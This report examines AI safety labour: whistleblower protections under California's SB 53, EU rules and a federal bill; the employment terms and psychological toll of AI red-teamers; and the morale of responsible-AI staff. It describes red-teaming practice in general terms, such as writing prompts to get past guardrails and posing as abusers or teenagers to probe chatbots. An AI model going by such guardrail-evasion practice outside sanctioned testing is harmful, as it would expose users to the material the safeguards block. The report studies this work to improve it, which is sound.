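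Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises companies to notify all employees of these rights, although the act requires notice only for covered employees. Wider notice would help, because many employees can't be sure whether they are covered. It is too early to judge how well the act works, because the attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports isn't due until 2027.

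The European rules protect far more people. The 2019 directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including the self-employed and staff of subcontractors. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal, the employer has to prove that the harm had another cause. The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

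In Europe, protection covers only reports that concern a breach of the law. But the AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an evaluator who sees such a developer ignore a serious danger may be witnessing a breach. Going public is protected mainly when an authority has failed to act within a set time, usually three months, or when the public is in imminent danger. A researcher dismissed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use these rules against an American employer.

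Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, traces the bill partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements. The bill would let whistleblowers who suffered retaliation get their jobs back, with back pay and damages, according to the announcement on Capitol Releases. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration.

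Sayidali and colleagues prefer the bill's test of a "substantial and specific" danger to California's because it sets no minimum number of casualties. They note that federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up. In their example, an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body would have had uncertain protection under existing law but a much clearer claim under the bill.

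The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has support but has not come to a vote. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that wrote to the committee's chairman in favour of the bill, and WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows no progress beyond that committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment gives the protections their best chance of becoming law because Congress passes a defence bill every year, but the politics are difficult. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September. Congress does not appear to have enacted either the whistleblower bill or the amendment by early December.

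### A dismissal under SB 53

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a large developer in San Francisco finds that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Her managers plan to release it without the safeguards that the company's framework requires. She sends the test results to a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company finds out and dismisses her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

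Her employer has trained a large enough model to fall under the act, and she is a covered employee because her job is to test for this kind of danger. Her disclosure also qualifies, since she has good reason to believe that the release would endanger the public and the danger is of a kind the act lists. The act also covers disclosures of violations, such as a large developer failing to follow its published framework, but only if the violation has already happened. She can't rely on that ground yet because the company has not released the model.

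Her claim fails because she sent the results to a private nonprofit evaluator, which is not one of the four kinds of recipient the act names. It doesn't matter that the nonprofit has the expertise to understand the finding or already works with the company. If she had sent the same file to the attorney general, or to evaluators employed by a federal agency, the company could not lawfully have dismissed her for it.

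The outcome is less certain if she had warned her manager first, because that warning is a protected disclosure. She would have to show that it was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. A dated email to her manager may help her more than technical evidence. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway because of the leak. She could respond with examples of colleagues who had shared documents with the same nonprofit and kept their jobs. Aschenbrenner's case, which predates the act, also involved both an internal warning and an alleged leak.

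Now suppose a biologist on a six-week contract finds the problem. If the biologist sends the results to the nonprofit and the company ends the contract, the biologist's claim fails for the same reason as the evaluator's. The company could also end the contract because of a report to the attorney general without breaking this part of the law, since the act protects employees and doesn't mention contractors.

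The biologist might get round this by claiming to be an employee under California's labour law, which presumes that a worker is one unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing models is arguably part of an AI developer's usual business. However, the law has many exceptions, and the legal employer of someone who works for a staffing agency may be the agency. A court would have to accept that the biologist was an employee before it considered the retaliation. The proposed federal amendment would remove that problem, as European law already has. The gap matters because companies rely on outside experts for much of their red-teaming, often under strict confidentiality terms.

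The evaluator's case resembles part of the dispute over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals, which concerned contact with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for mishandling information. Even if the researchers' account is accurate, SB 53 would probably not protect what they told METR, though it might protect concerns they raised with managers.

Employees can avoid the worst mistakes by getting advice before they send anything. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, helps people find free legal counsel and encourages them to ask for help before they are in a crisis.

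### Dissent in public in 2026

Most public dissent in 2026 disclosed no secrets. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

*Right to Warn*, the 2024 letter, had thirteen signatories and criticised employers for silencing their staff, while *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,100 and made a request to the government. An employer can dismiss three people and carry on, but it can hardly dismiss hundreds when researchers are so scarce. Signing was also safer because the request suited some executives, who would find it easier to slow down if their rivals had to do the same. *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore better evidence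 of what staff believe than of how much criticism companies will tolerate.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training rather than safety, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years at the lab, but Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Before that he worked at OpenAI.

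Mills (2026) reports in that *Scoop* interview that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Coxon said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, which answers the suspicion that dire warnings are advertising. He still owns shares in OpenAI, a direct competitor, but this seems unlikely to be his motive, since his warning was about the whole industry.

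Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He expected that it might, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", and he thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive. Whistleblower law does little to protect someone in his position, because he had no violation to report, his job probably didn't make him a covered employee, and he addressed the public instead of an authority. He was protected because he gave an opinion and revealed no secrets. Under an agreement like the one OpenAI used before May 2024, a longer-serving colleague who resigned and voiced the same opinion could have lost vested shares.

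Coxon's colleagues reacted in a way that was more unusual than the resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger is one of the people responsible for finding such a plan. He and others who supported Coxon kept working at Anthropic, so the company evidently tolerates a good deal of public pessimism from senior staff. This doesn't show whether it would be as tolerant of a junior employee who criticised a particular launch.

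Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI made a similar pledge and paused training of its most capable models. They also report that leading executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing of these steps, but new break-ins by AI agents also became public that month, and OpenAI had already paused some training in August.

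### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors give staff an option between reporting to a manager and going to the authorities. An employee can discuss a finding with an independent expert who already has permission to see confidential material.

Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR staff have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described its scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire take part, each within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

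The power to redact is reasonable, since a safety report shouldn't help anyone steal a model. Its effect depends on who decides what counts as confidential, and at both companies the developer has at least the first say. A developer may most want to remove the sentence that matters most to the public. Readers can allow for this if the report marks each redaction and gives a reason. SB 53 requires developers to explain redactions in the safety documents they publish under the act, but it doesn't require this for an assessor's own report.

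Delay matters most before a launch, because a warning published three weeks after release can't influence the decision to release. OpenAI can "request" a delay, which suggests that an assessor may refuse. But the assessor might agree because the next project will need OpenAI's cooperation.

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but it overstates METR's independence. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away if it dislikes their conclusions, whereas an AI company can let its agreement with METR lapse. Doing so would have some downside for the company, because SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model for catastrophic risk.

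The main limit on using embedded assessors as a channel for dissent is the rules for talking to them. Answering an assessor's question within the agreed scope is part of an employee's job, but volunteering a document about a different model may be a leak. Assessors are not protected recipients under SB 53, even when they work inside the company. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang asked OpenAI for clear rules about such conversations after they lost their jobs. A written rule that staff may show an assessor anything relevant to safety would pose little risk to a company, because the assessor has already agreed to keep its secrets.

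## How do red-teamers work, and on what terms?

Contractors do much of the red-teaming at AI companies, and California's whistleblower law doesn't mention them. Outsiders know little about their working lives. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that few researchers, if any, had studied red-teamers themselves, and that non-disclosure agreements often kept the work secret.

### Four working arrangements

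Permanent staff usually have the best terms. They have job security and a salary, and they know how the models work. Related safety posts at OpenAI pay several hundred thousand dollars a year. But *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that employees may be unable to refuse an unpleasant assignment or raise concerns in public.

Red-teamers inside an organisation can also have low status. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people who worked in or close to red-teaming in China. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. On a government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the "blue team", which defends and repairs the system.

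Invited experts bring knowledge that a company lacks. OpenAI asked more than 50 of them to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies often reward such experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of their models instead of money. That may suit a salaried professor, but it keeps out people who can't afford to work without pay.

Vendors are outside firms that hire workers for an AI company's projects, often by the hour and often abroad. Some of the work needs no expertise. For an early project, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained online workers and told them to "make the AI behave badly".

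Volunteers test models at public events or in their own time. More than 2,000 took part at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, including people who couldn't program. Bounty hunters also work on their own, but a company pays them for findings it accepts. Average pay can be low even when the prize is large, because the losers earn nothing. If 200 people each spend 20 hours trying for a single $10,000 prize, they earn an average of $2.50 an hour.

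The table gives typical terms, though individual contracts vary.

| | Permanent staff | Invited experts | Vendor workers | Volunteers and bounty hunters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Salary, often with equity | A fee, free model use or prestige | Hourly or by the task | Nothing, or a prize for an accepted finding |
| Length | Open-ended | One project | Until the client or vendor ends it | One event or one report |
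| Confidentiality | Employment contract | Project agreement | Agreement with the vendor | Rules of the event or bounty |
| Access | Unreleased models and internal knowledge | Early versions, usually for tests in their own field | Whatever the task requires | Mostly released models |
| Credit | Sometimes as authors of papers | Sometimes by name in a system card | Rarely any | Public thanks or a ranking |

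### Vendor work in 2025 and 2026

Vendor jobs can disappear quickly. In April 2026 Covalen, a Dublin firm that works for Meta, told staff that 720 jobs were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. It had put 400 at risk the previous November. The workers' tasks included writing prompts to get past safety guardrails, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026), though not all of them were red-teamers.

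Many of the Covalen workers had been there for less than two years and would get no severance. The firm offered the others only the legal minimum, based on two weeks' pay for each year of service. Their union also wanted Meta to drop a six-month "cooling-off" period before workers could take jobs with its other vendors. For workers whose main experience is on Meta projects, those vendors are the most obvious next employers, and the rule delays such a move just when they have lost their income.

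Scale AI, which supplies testing and training data to several AI developers, dropped 12 red-team contractors in 2025. The news digest *Scale AI Cuts 12 Red Team Contractors After $14B Meta Investment* reports that the company attributed the cuts to performance and said they affected a small part of the team. Insiders blamed a decline in specialised work after Meta invested in the firm. Both explanations could be true, since a company with less work may use performance to decide whom to drop.

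Published pay rates for vendor red-teamers are scarce, so the best guide is pay for data labelling, a related job. Futurism's *Short Changed* describes a Meta project that ended early, after which the vendor, Mercor, offered workers a very similar one at $16 an hour instead of $21. At $16, a full-time worker would earn about $33,000 a year, but few contractors can count on full-time hours. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* reports that an AI trainer whom Uber recruited at $150 an hour never received any hours.

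Insecure work also makes people reluctant to complain. In 2025, Google ended the contracts of more than 200 people who worked on its AI products. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reports that some were told the project was winding down, while others suspected they had lost their jobs over complaints about pay and conditions. That suspicion may be wrong, but a red-teamer who hears such stories has a reason to keep quiet about a bad assignment.

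### How the work can do harm

Unlike content moderators, who read what other people have written, red-teamers have to write disturbing material themselves. Suppose a contractor is checking whether a chatbot would help an adult groom a child. She reads about how abusers talk, then writes a message in an abuser's voice. If the model refuses, she has to think harder like an abuser to write a more persuasive message. If it complies, her attempt has succeeded, and she has to read a page of repellent text closely enough to rate the harm. She then records how she obtained it and starts again.

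A red-teamer may also write as the victim. An AI trainer who tested guardrails for Meta described "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile", according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries its own risks. They cite earlier research in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves. One possible explanation is moral injury, the distress that comes from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral code.

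Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can harm the people who do it, even though they know nobody else gets hurt. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and they still showed weaker signs when she communicated only by text. This makes the hazard plausible, but stress during an experiment is only weak evidence of lasting illness. Pendse and colleagues also compare red-teamers with soldiers who have killed and with slaughterhouse workers, but these comparisons are weaker because those people caused real deaths.

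The most direct measurements of red-teaming work come from Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many employers and families look down on. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Attempts averaged almost seven exchanges, and one took 26.

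Participants' distress, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose between the start and end of the task. The average rise was slightly larger than one standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers count as a large effect. By the end, participants also thought that others valued their group less, though their self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

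Kim and colleagues had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an employer that screens less carefully might see worse reactions. But the study had no comparison group doing an equally tiring task without the insults, and people who test a model for prejudice against their own group may suffer more than a chemist testing for weapons knowledge. No participants reported lasting distress. Fourteen wanted more time, and many felt empowered by protecting people like themselves. Anthropic's early online workers also felt positive about their tasks, according to Pendse and colleagues. The hazard seems real but uneven, and nobody has measured the effects of doing this work for months.

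### Remedies from other jobs

Actors can have trouble leaving a role. Some have had their character's nightmares or mistaken the character's thoughts for their own. Drama teachers therefore use "de-roling", a routine that returns the actor to their own identity, and debriefing, in which the cast discuss how their parts made them feel. A red-teamer could do something similar by using a separate computer profile and username for attacks, logging out at the end of a session, and then talking to colleagues from an ordinary account.

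Therapists can become discouraged by work that never ends. Constant contact with suffering can also wear down their sympathy, a condition called compassion fatigue, and a monotonous caseload makes it worse. Pendse and colleagues suggest giving red-teamers varied projects, so that nobody spends a whole year on child abuse. They also borrow from conflict photographers, who treat disturbing images like radiation and keep track of their exposure.

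Content moderators are the closest comparison because they too are exposed to disturbing material all day, often as contractors bound to secrecy. To limit the exposure, moderators make images smaller or turn off the sound. In one study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while those who used mental health services were not. People in the worst state are the most likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Many moderators also avoided counsellors for fear that their employer would hear about it or that they would upset the counsellor.

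Pendse and colleagues also think steadier employment would help. A permanent job can bring health insurance, gives people regular colleagues to talk to, and may make it easier to refuse a task. They suggest a professional body, like the American actors' union, that could bargain for paid recovery time and help contractors get health cover.

There is hardly any evidence from red-teamers that these measures work. Pendse and colleagues did not test their proposals. *AURA (2024)* recommends individual support in wellness, tools, recruitment and retention for people who handle harmful content. Its researchers checked the recommendations in workshops, which can show whether people find them sensible but not whether they help. Kim and colleagues offered a five-minute breathing exercise and a debriefing only after taking their last measurements, so their results don't show whether either helped.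 A company could run a fair trial cheaply by giving half its red-teamers, chosen at random, twenty minutes after each session to step out of the role they had been playing, then comparing the two groups' distress and sleep after a month.

Companies don't need to wait for a trial before giving people warnings and a real chance to refuse. In *Scale's role in building a safer internet*, Scale AI describes advance warnings, weekly wellness sessions and the freedom to leave a project at any time without losing access to other work. Best of AI's *Docs show how freelancers test AI by creating harmful prompts*, a brief summary of the company's training documents, adds that freelancers can't opt out of particular categories of risk once they have an assignment. Both accounts can be true if workers may leave a whole project but can't stay on it and refuse one category, such as suicide. In that case,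 a worker who refuses loses their hours on the project, at least until they find another project.

In interviews in China, Ren and colleagues found that most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. At one, managers treated men's discomfort with testing AI-generated pornography as a reason to reassign them, and gradually moved the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

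Gillespie and colleagues argue that low use of support is poor evidence that people don't need it. Their example is the DEF CON event, whose organisers took it as a good sign that nobody had used the on-call therapists. Volunteers at such a short event may well have been fine, but they may also not have wanted to approach a therapist in front of other hackers.

### What happens to a finding

A vendor worker's finding may be one row in a very long spreadsheet, whereas an employee's report goes to colleagues who rank it and can ask questions about it.

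In a Meta project internally named Cannes, hundreds of Covalen contractors posed as teenagers and asked rival chatbots about suicide, drugs and sex. They copied the replies into spreadsheets, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, relaying a WIRED investigation. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* reports that one round in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts, or about 150 per person if 300 people took part.

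The chatbots belonged to OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, and none of them knew about the tests. Meta called the project routine safety work, and it may have helped Meta compare its own products with others. But the contractors were documenting dangers to children in systems that Meta couldn't repair, so their findings could not lead to fixes in those systems unless Meta passed them on.

Findings can also have little effect because they arrive late. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red-teaming that began after the software was finished, and four said it began just before release. Fixing a serious fault at that stage is expensive. One tester's team broke into a weather-forecasting system and paused the sensors connected to its AI. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. Another tester recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day that the blue team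 ought to win, to avoid trouble later.

The bosses in these two cases cared more about the result of the exercise than about the fault, which is strong evidence of symbolic work. Both cases come from a small group of interviewees in one country, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience, so they don't show how common this is. An engineer at an online shopping company said regulators were unlikely to single it out, so it wouldn't be the worst on safety but would "aim to be the second least" compliant.

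Red-teamers learn even less often what happened after they reported a fault. Content moderators were most motivated when they knew they had helped save someone, but they had no regular way of finding out. Pendse and colleagues recommend telling red-teamers which safeguards came out of their work. This would take little effort and would also improve the testing, since someone who learns why reviewers dismissed a report can write a better one next time. An employer may need to keep some technical details secret, but it can tell a contractor that it fixed the fault without explaining how.

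The public learns even less about individual findings. A system card usually describes the kinds of danger the company tested for and how the model did, often with a few examples, but it seldom traces a single finding from discovery to repair. The University of Washington's *Who Sees the Dark for AI?* (2026) proposes that such documents also say who reviewed dangerous material, for how long, whether they could refuse, and what care they had after the contract ended. A company that had to publish this information would have a reason to improve its reviewers' working conditions.

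### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) raised the charge of security theatre, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They objected mainly to treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk. The practice has no clear guidelines or reporting standards, so a company that spent an afternoon red-teaming a model can make the same announcement as one that spent months. Feffer and colleagues want organisations to define what a test is for, match it to a realistic threat, and decide in advance what they will report, disclose and repair.

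One expert in the Chinese interviews received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot could pass this test and still give a depressed teenager terrible advice, because the test only checks for words on the list.

The best reply to the charge of symbolic hiring is that red-teamers find faults that companies then fix. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team found a video-processing product that relied on an outdated component an attacker could exploit. The company also alternated attacks on its Phi-3 language models with safety training, so that each set of findings shaped the next version.

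Companies also have a selfish reason to take the work seriously. Business customers want chatbots that behave predictably, and Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the first company to make its models predictable could capture the market. This motive is strongest for faults that customers notice and much weaker for dangers to other people.

Neither argument shows how often findings lead to repairs. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft's research division, cite the 100-products paper but write that it is "unclear how many issues identified through red-teaming efforts have been mitigated". Microsoft chose its own examples, and it could have fixed some faults in each of the hundred products while leaving many others untouched. A company could answer most of the criticism by publishing how many serious faults its red-teamers reported, how many it fixed, and how many of the repairs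 withstood a second attack.

A company could estimate how many faults its testers missed. Suppose two teams test the same model separately. The first finds 40 faults and the second finds 50, including 20 that the first also found. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so it has probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 100. Together the teams have found 70, leaving about 30. Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is likely to be too low, because a fault that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other, but it is more informative than a statement that experts tested the model.

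### What automation leaves for people

Automated red-teaming uses software, often another AI model, to write attacks and judge the replies. In interviews by Ren and colleagues, 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on them, calling them inaccurate or badly suited to their needs. Models have improved greatly since then, so those complaints are probably out of date for routine attacks. Meta now plans to use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules and to rely less on vendors, according to The Journal.

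One interviewee needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a system, but good examples were scarce. He decided what was worth attacking and had ChatGPT rewrite each example in many versions. His team adopted the method and began to lead the exercises against a larger blue team.

Red-teaming also needs people to notice harms that nobody has defined, as the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o did. In the Korean study, a private tutor had heard that parents in one area usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities. He had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor and then phones a friend to discuss the tutor. A tool could have produced many variations on that scene, but somebody first had to suspect that such conversations happen. People must also decide whether a subtle reply is harmful and check that the automated judge isn't approving replies it has misinterpreted.

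Automation could make the remaining work more interesting, but also harder to bear. Suppose a red-teamer handles 100 conversations a day, ten of them deeply disturbing, and software takes over 80 of the milder ones. If her employer brings her back up to 100 with the same mix as the remaining 20, she will handle 50 disturbing conversations a day. Pendse and colleagues expect such a shift, because people will have to produce the extreme material that automated tools handle badly. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies will also spend less on looking after the remaining workers, on the assumption that machines now do the job. An employer that automates the easy attacks would also need to cut each person's daily quota, and hourly workers would then need a higher rate to earn the same.

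## What do studies find about morale and careers?

Red-teamers can suffer from the material they handle, but most research on morale concerns responsible AI practitioners, whose main complaint is that their companies put other things first.

### More professional, but still a low priority

The widest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies. They began with 45 studies they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other disciplines, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that collected evidence from people in industry. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only two used controlled experiments.

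More than 120 of the 161 studies, about three-quarters, mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in papers from both 2019 and 2025, so the problem has persisted. Practitioners often have to fit their tests into product teams' timetables and budgets, which may leave time for only a superficial check for bias. Leaders tend to resist responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups find it even harder than large companies to make room for the work.

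These figures count papers, not companies or people. Several papers may describe the same few large employers, and a paper counts the same whether two or twenty of its participants complained. So the review doesn't show that three-quarters of companies neglect the work.

Deng and colleagues also found progress. In the early studies, developers sometimes discovered bias by accident and raised it at the water cooler. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated job titles and established procedures for testing fairness. Part of this change may come from sampling, because researchers could recruit people with such titles only once companies had created them. One of the reviewed studies avoids that problem because Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought AI ethics had become more important over that period.

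Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion. They know the field well, but they have a stake in how it is perceived. The authors' jobs are a stronger reason to doubt the finding of growing professionalism than the finding that companies neglect responsible AI, which is unflattering to large technology companies.

### Work that depends on individuals

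*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the low priority given to responsible AI work affected the people doing it. It is based on interviews with 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen of the 26 worked on their projects alone. Eleven did the work on top of their official jobs, and the other 15 had official roles in it. Of those 15, eight had come from outside the organisation and seven had moved from another job within it.

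The volunteers could achieve a lot. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model nearing release. But they did this work without pay, and some put their own promotion at risk to keep their employer out of trouble.

Ali and colleagues call such people "ethics entrepreneurs". They lack the authority to change products, so they have to win over colleagues one at a time. One interviewee (pseudonym Kate) rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another, Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, undo this work by separating ethics entrepreneurs from the colleagues they have won over.

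The personal risk comes from the lack of formal authority. Unless a company requires an ethics review before every launch, a reviewer who objects looks like one employee choosing to get in everyone's way, rather than someone doing their job. Dave started the AI ethics work at one company but left because he expected to be the one who would discover a problem just before a launch and have to tell the team to stop, with nothing to protect him if they resented it.

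Ali and colleagues found that the risk weighed most on people from groups that face discrimination. One woman of colour felt she had to speak up whenever she thought something terrible was happening, in her team or elsewhere in the company. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many of those who refused mentioned non-disclosure agreements or other worries about privacy. We can't tell whether those who refused were less happy than those who agreed, since people may say no because they are frightened or because they are content but busy.

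Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Rakova and colleagues did their interviews three years before ChatGPT, and the share of volunteers is probably lower now that more companies have official posts. The findings about lack of authority are less dated. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

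### Burnout and moral fatigue

Burnout usually means some combination of emotional exhaustion, detachment from other people and a weaker sense of achievement. An interviewer can't diagnose it from a few complaints about deadlines.

Deng and colleagues link burnout to understaffing, which leads practitioners to take on tasks beyond their official role to keep the work going. The table shows how many studies they cite for this and related findings.

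| Finding | Studies cited |
|---|---|
| Companies give the work low priority | More than 120 |
| Lack of time, staff or support discourages practitioners | 18 |
| Practitioners can't do the work to their own standard | 11 |
| Colleagues avoid the work and choose better-funded projects | 8 |
| Understaffing contributes to burnout | 6 |
| Some posts are fragile and insecure | 3 |

There is less evidence for the more personal claims. The claim about burnout rests on a handful of studies, most of them probably small. Burnout could still be common, since many of the studies were about tools or procedures and may not have covered exhaustion. The finding on insecure jobs applies only to designers, policy staff and people who work with users. It comes from three studies, including the one by Rakova and colleagues.

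In that study, a few interviewees described stress, and the interviewers noticed that some people's voices changed when discussing accountability or ethical tensions. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020. A few of any 26 professionals would probably change jobs within a year, so these departures are only weak evidence of a problem.

Malone-Gawu's doctoral dissertation on AI bias, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), gives the most direct account of moral fatigue. Several interviewees were tired of raising fairness in meetings that always ended with targets and deadlines. One said, "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy." People from underrepresented groups felt more of this strain, especially when colleagues expected them to speak for their whole group.

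Malone-Gawu attributes the fatigue to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own standards. This is plausible, but the fatigue was a supplementary finding in a dissertation on another subject, which measured neither the fatigue nor the dissonance. The number of interviewees is also uncertain, because the abstract gives nine, the participant table lists ten and the findings chapter mentions eleven. Six of the ten in the table are founders or consultants, who can leave a frustrating client more easily than an employee can leave a job.

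Trust-and-safety staff, who deal with abuse and harmful content on online platforms, are a useful comparison. Shulruff and Menking (*I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, 2026) interviewed 47 of them, mostly managers and other experienced staff. The interviewees wanted to protect users, enjoyed difficult problems and thought highly of their colleagues. Like the ethics entrepreneurs, they also felt responsible for outcomes they had little power to change. All but two still worked in the technology sector, in trust and safety or a closely related field, and almost three-quarters had at least ten years' experience. The sample therefore leaves out most of the people who burned out and quit, and probably makes the work look more bearable than it is.

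Other studies of trust and safety are more negative. Shulruff and Menking cite interviews by Moran and colleagues with 20 professionals, some from AI platforms, about the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Job insecurity, extreme content and public misunderstanding of their work had harmed their well-being. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) reports that further layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft have made these careers even less secure. 5Rights Foundation (2025), which campaigns for children's safety online, collected testimony from current and former staff and concluded that they lacked "real authority". The interview study *Trust and Safety* reached a similar conclusion and found that staff also lacked visibility and resources.

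Some of this unhappiness may have little to do with safety. Lenny's Newsletter (2026) surveyed thousands of technology workers in product, engineering, design, sales and other functions. It found that burnout had risen by 11 points in a year and that four in ten feared losing their job. No one seems to have surveyed safety staff with the same questions, so we don't know whether they are more burned out than engineers at the same companies.

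### Do safety staff think their jobs are useless?

In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), the anthropologist David Graeber argued that a large share of paid work is so pointless that even the people doing it can't justify it. His category of "box-tickers", whose jobs let an organisation claim to be doing something it isn't, is close to symbolic hiring. He drew on a 2015 British poll in which 37% of workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

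The sociologists Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell tested Graeber's theory in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (2021), using a large European survey that asks workers how often they feel they are doing useful work. In 2015, 4.8% answered "rarely" or "never", down from 7.8% in 2005, although Graeber had expected such jobs to multiply. These answers were also more common among cleaners and refuse collectors, whose work Graeber considered useful, than among the office staff his theory was about. Workers were more likely to feel their work was useless if they had disrespectful managers and few chances to use their own ideas. Soffia and colleagues concluded that bad management can make useful work feel useless.

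The two surveys used different questions, which probably explains part of the gap between 37% and 5%. A payroll clerk might well deny making a meaningful contribution to the world but agree that paying people on time is useful. Even so, the European survey is a serious problem for Graeber's theory because it contradicts his predictions about who feels useless and whether their numbers are growing.

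The interviews with responsible AI practitioners mostly fit Soffia and colleagues' explanation. Practitioners say they believe in their work but face obstacles to doing it properly. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees also cared about protecting users. However, Shulruff and Menking cite an earlier study by Denyer Willis, based partly on 64 interviews, which concluded that trust-and-safety professionals mainly protect their companies. Employees could also find that work useful, though to the company rather than to users.

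Some evidence supports Graeber's idea of the box-ticker. In several of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners feared their work was becoming a paper exercise or admitted that documentation had become a matter of compliance. They blamed a lack of time and money. This suggests under-resourced jobs more than symbolic ones, although an employer who never meant to use the work would also have little reason to fund it properly.

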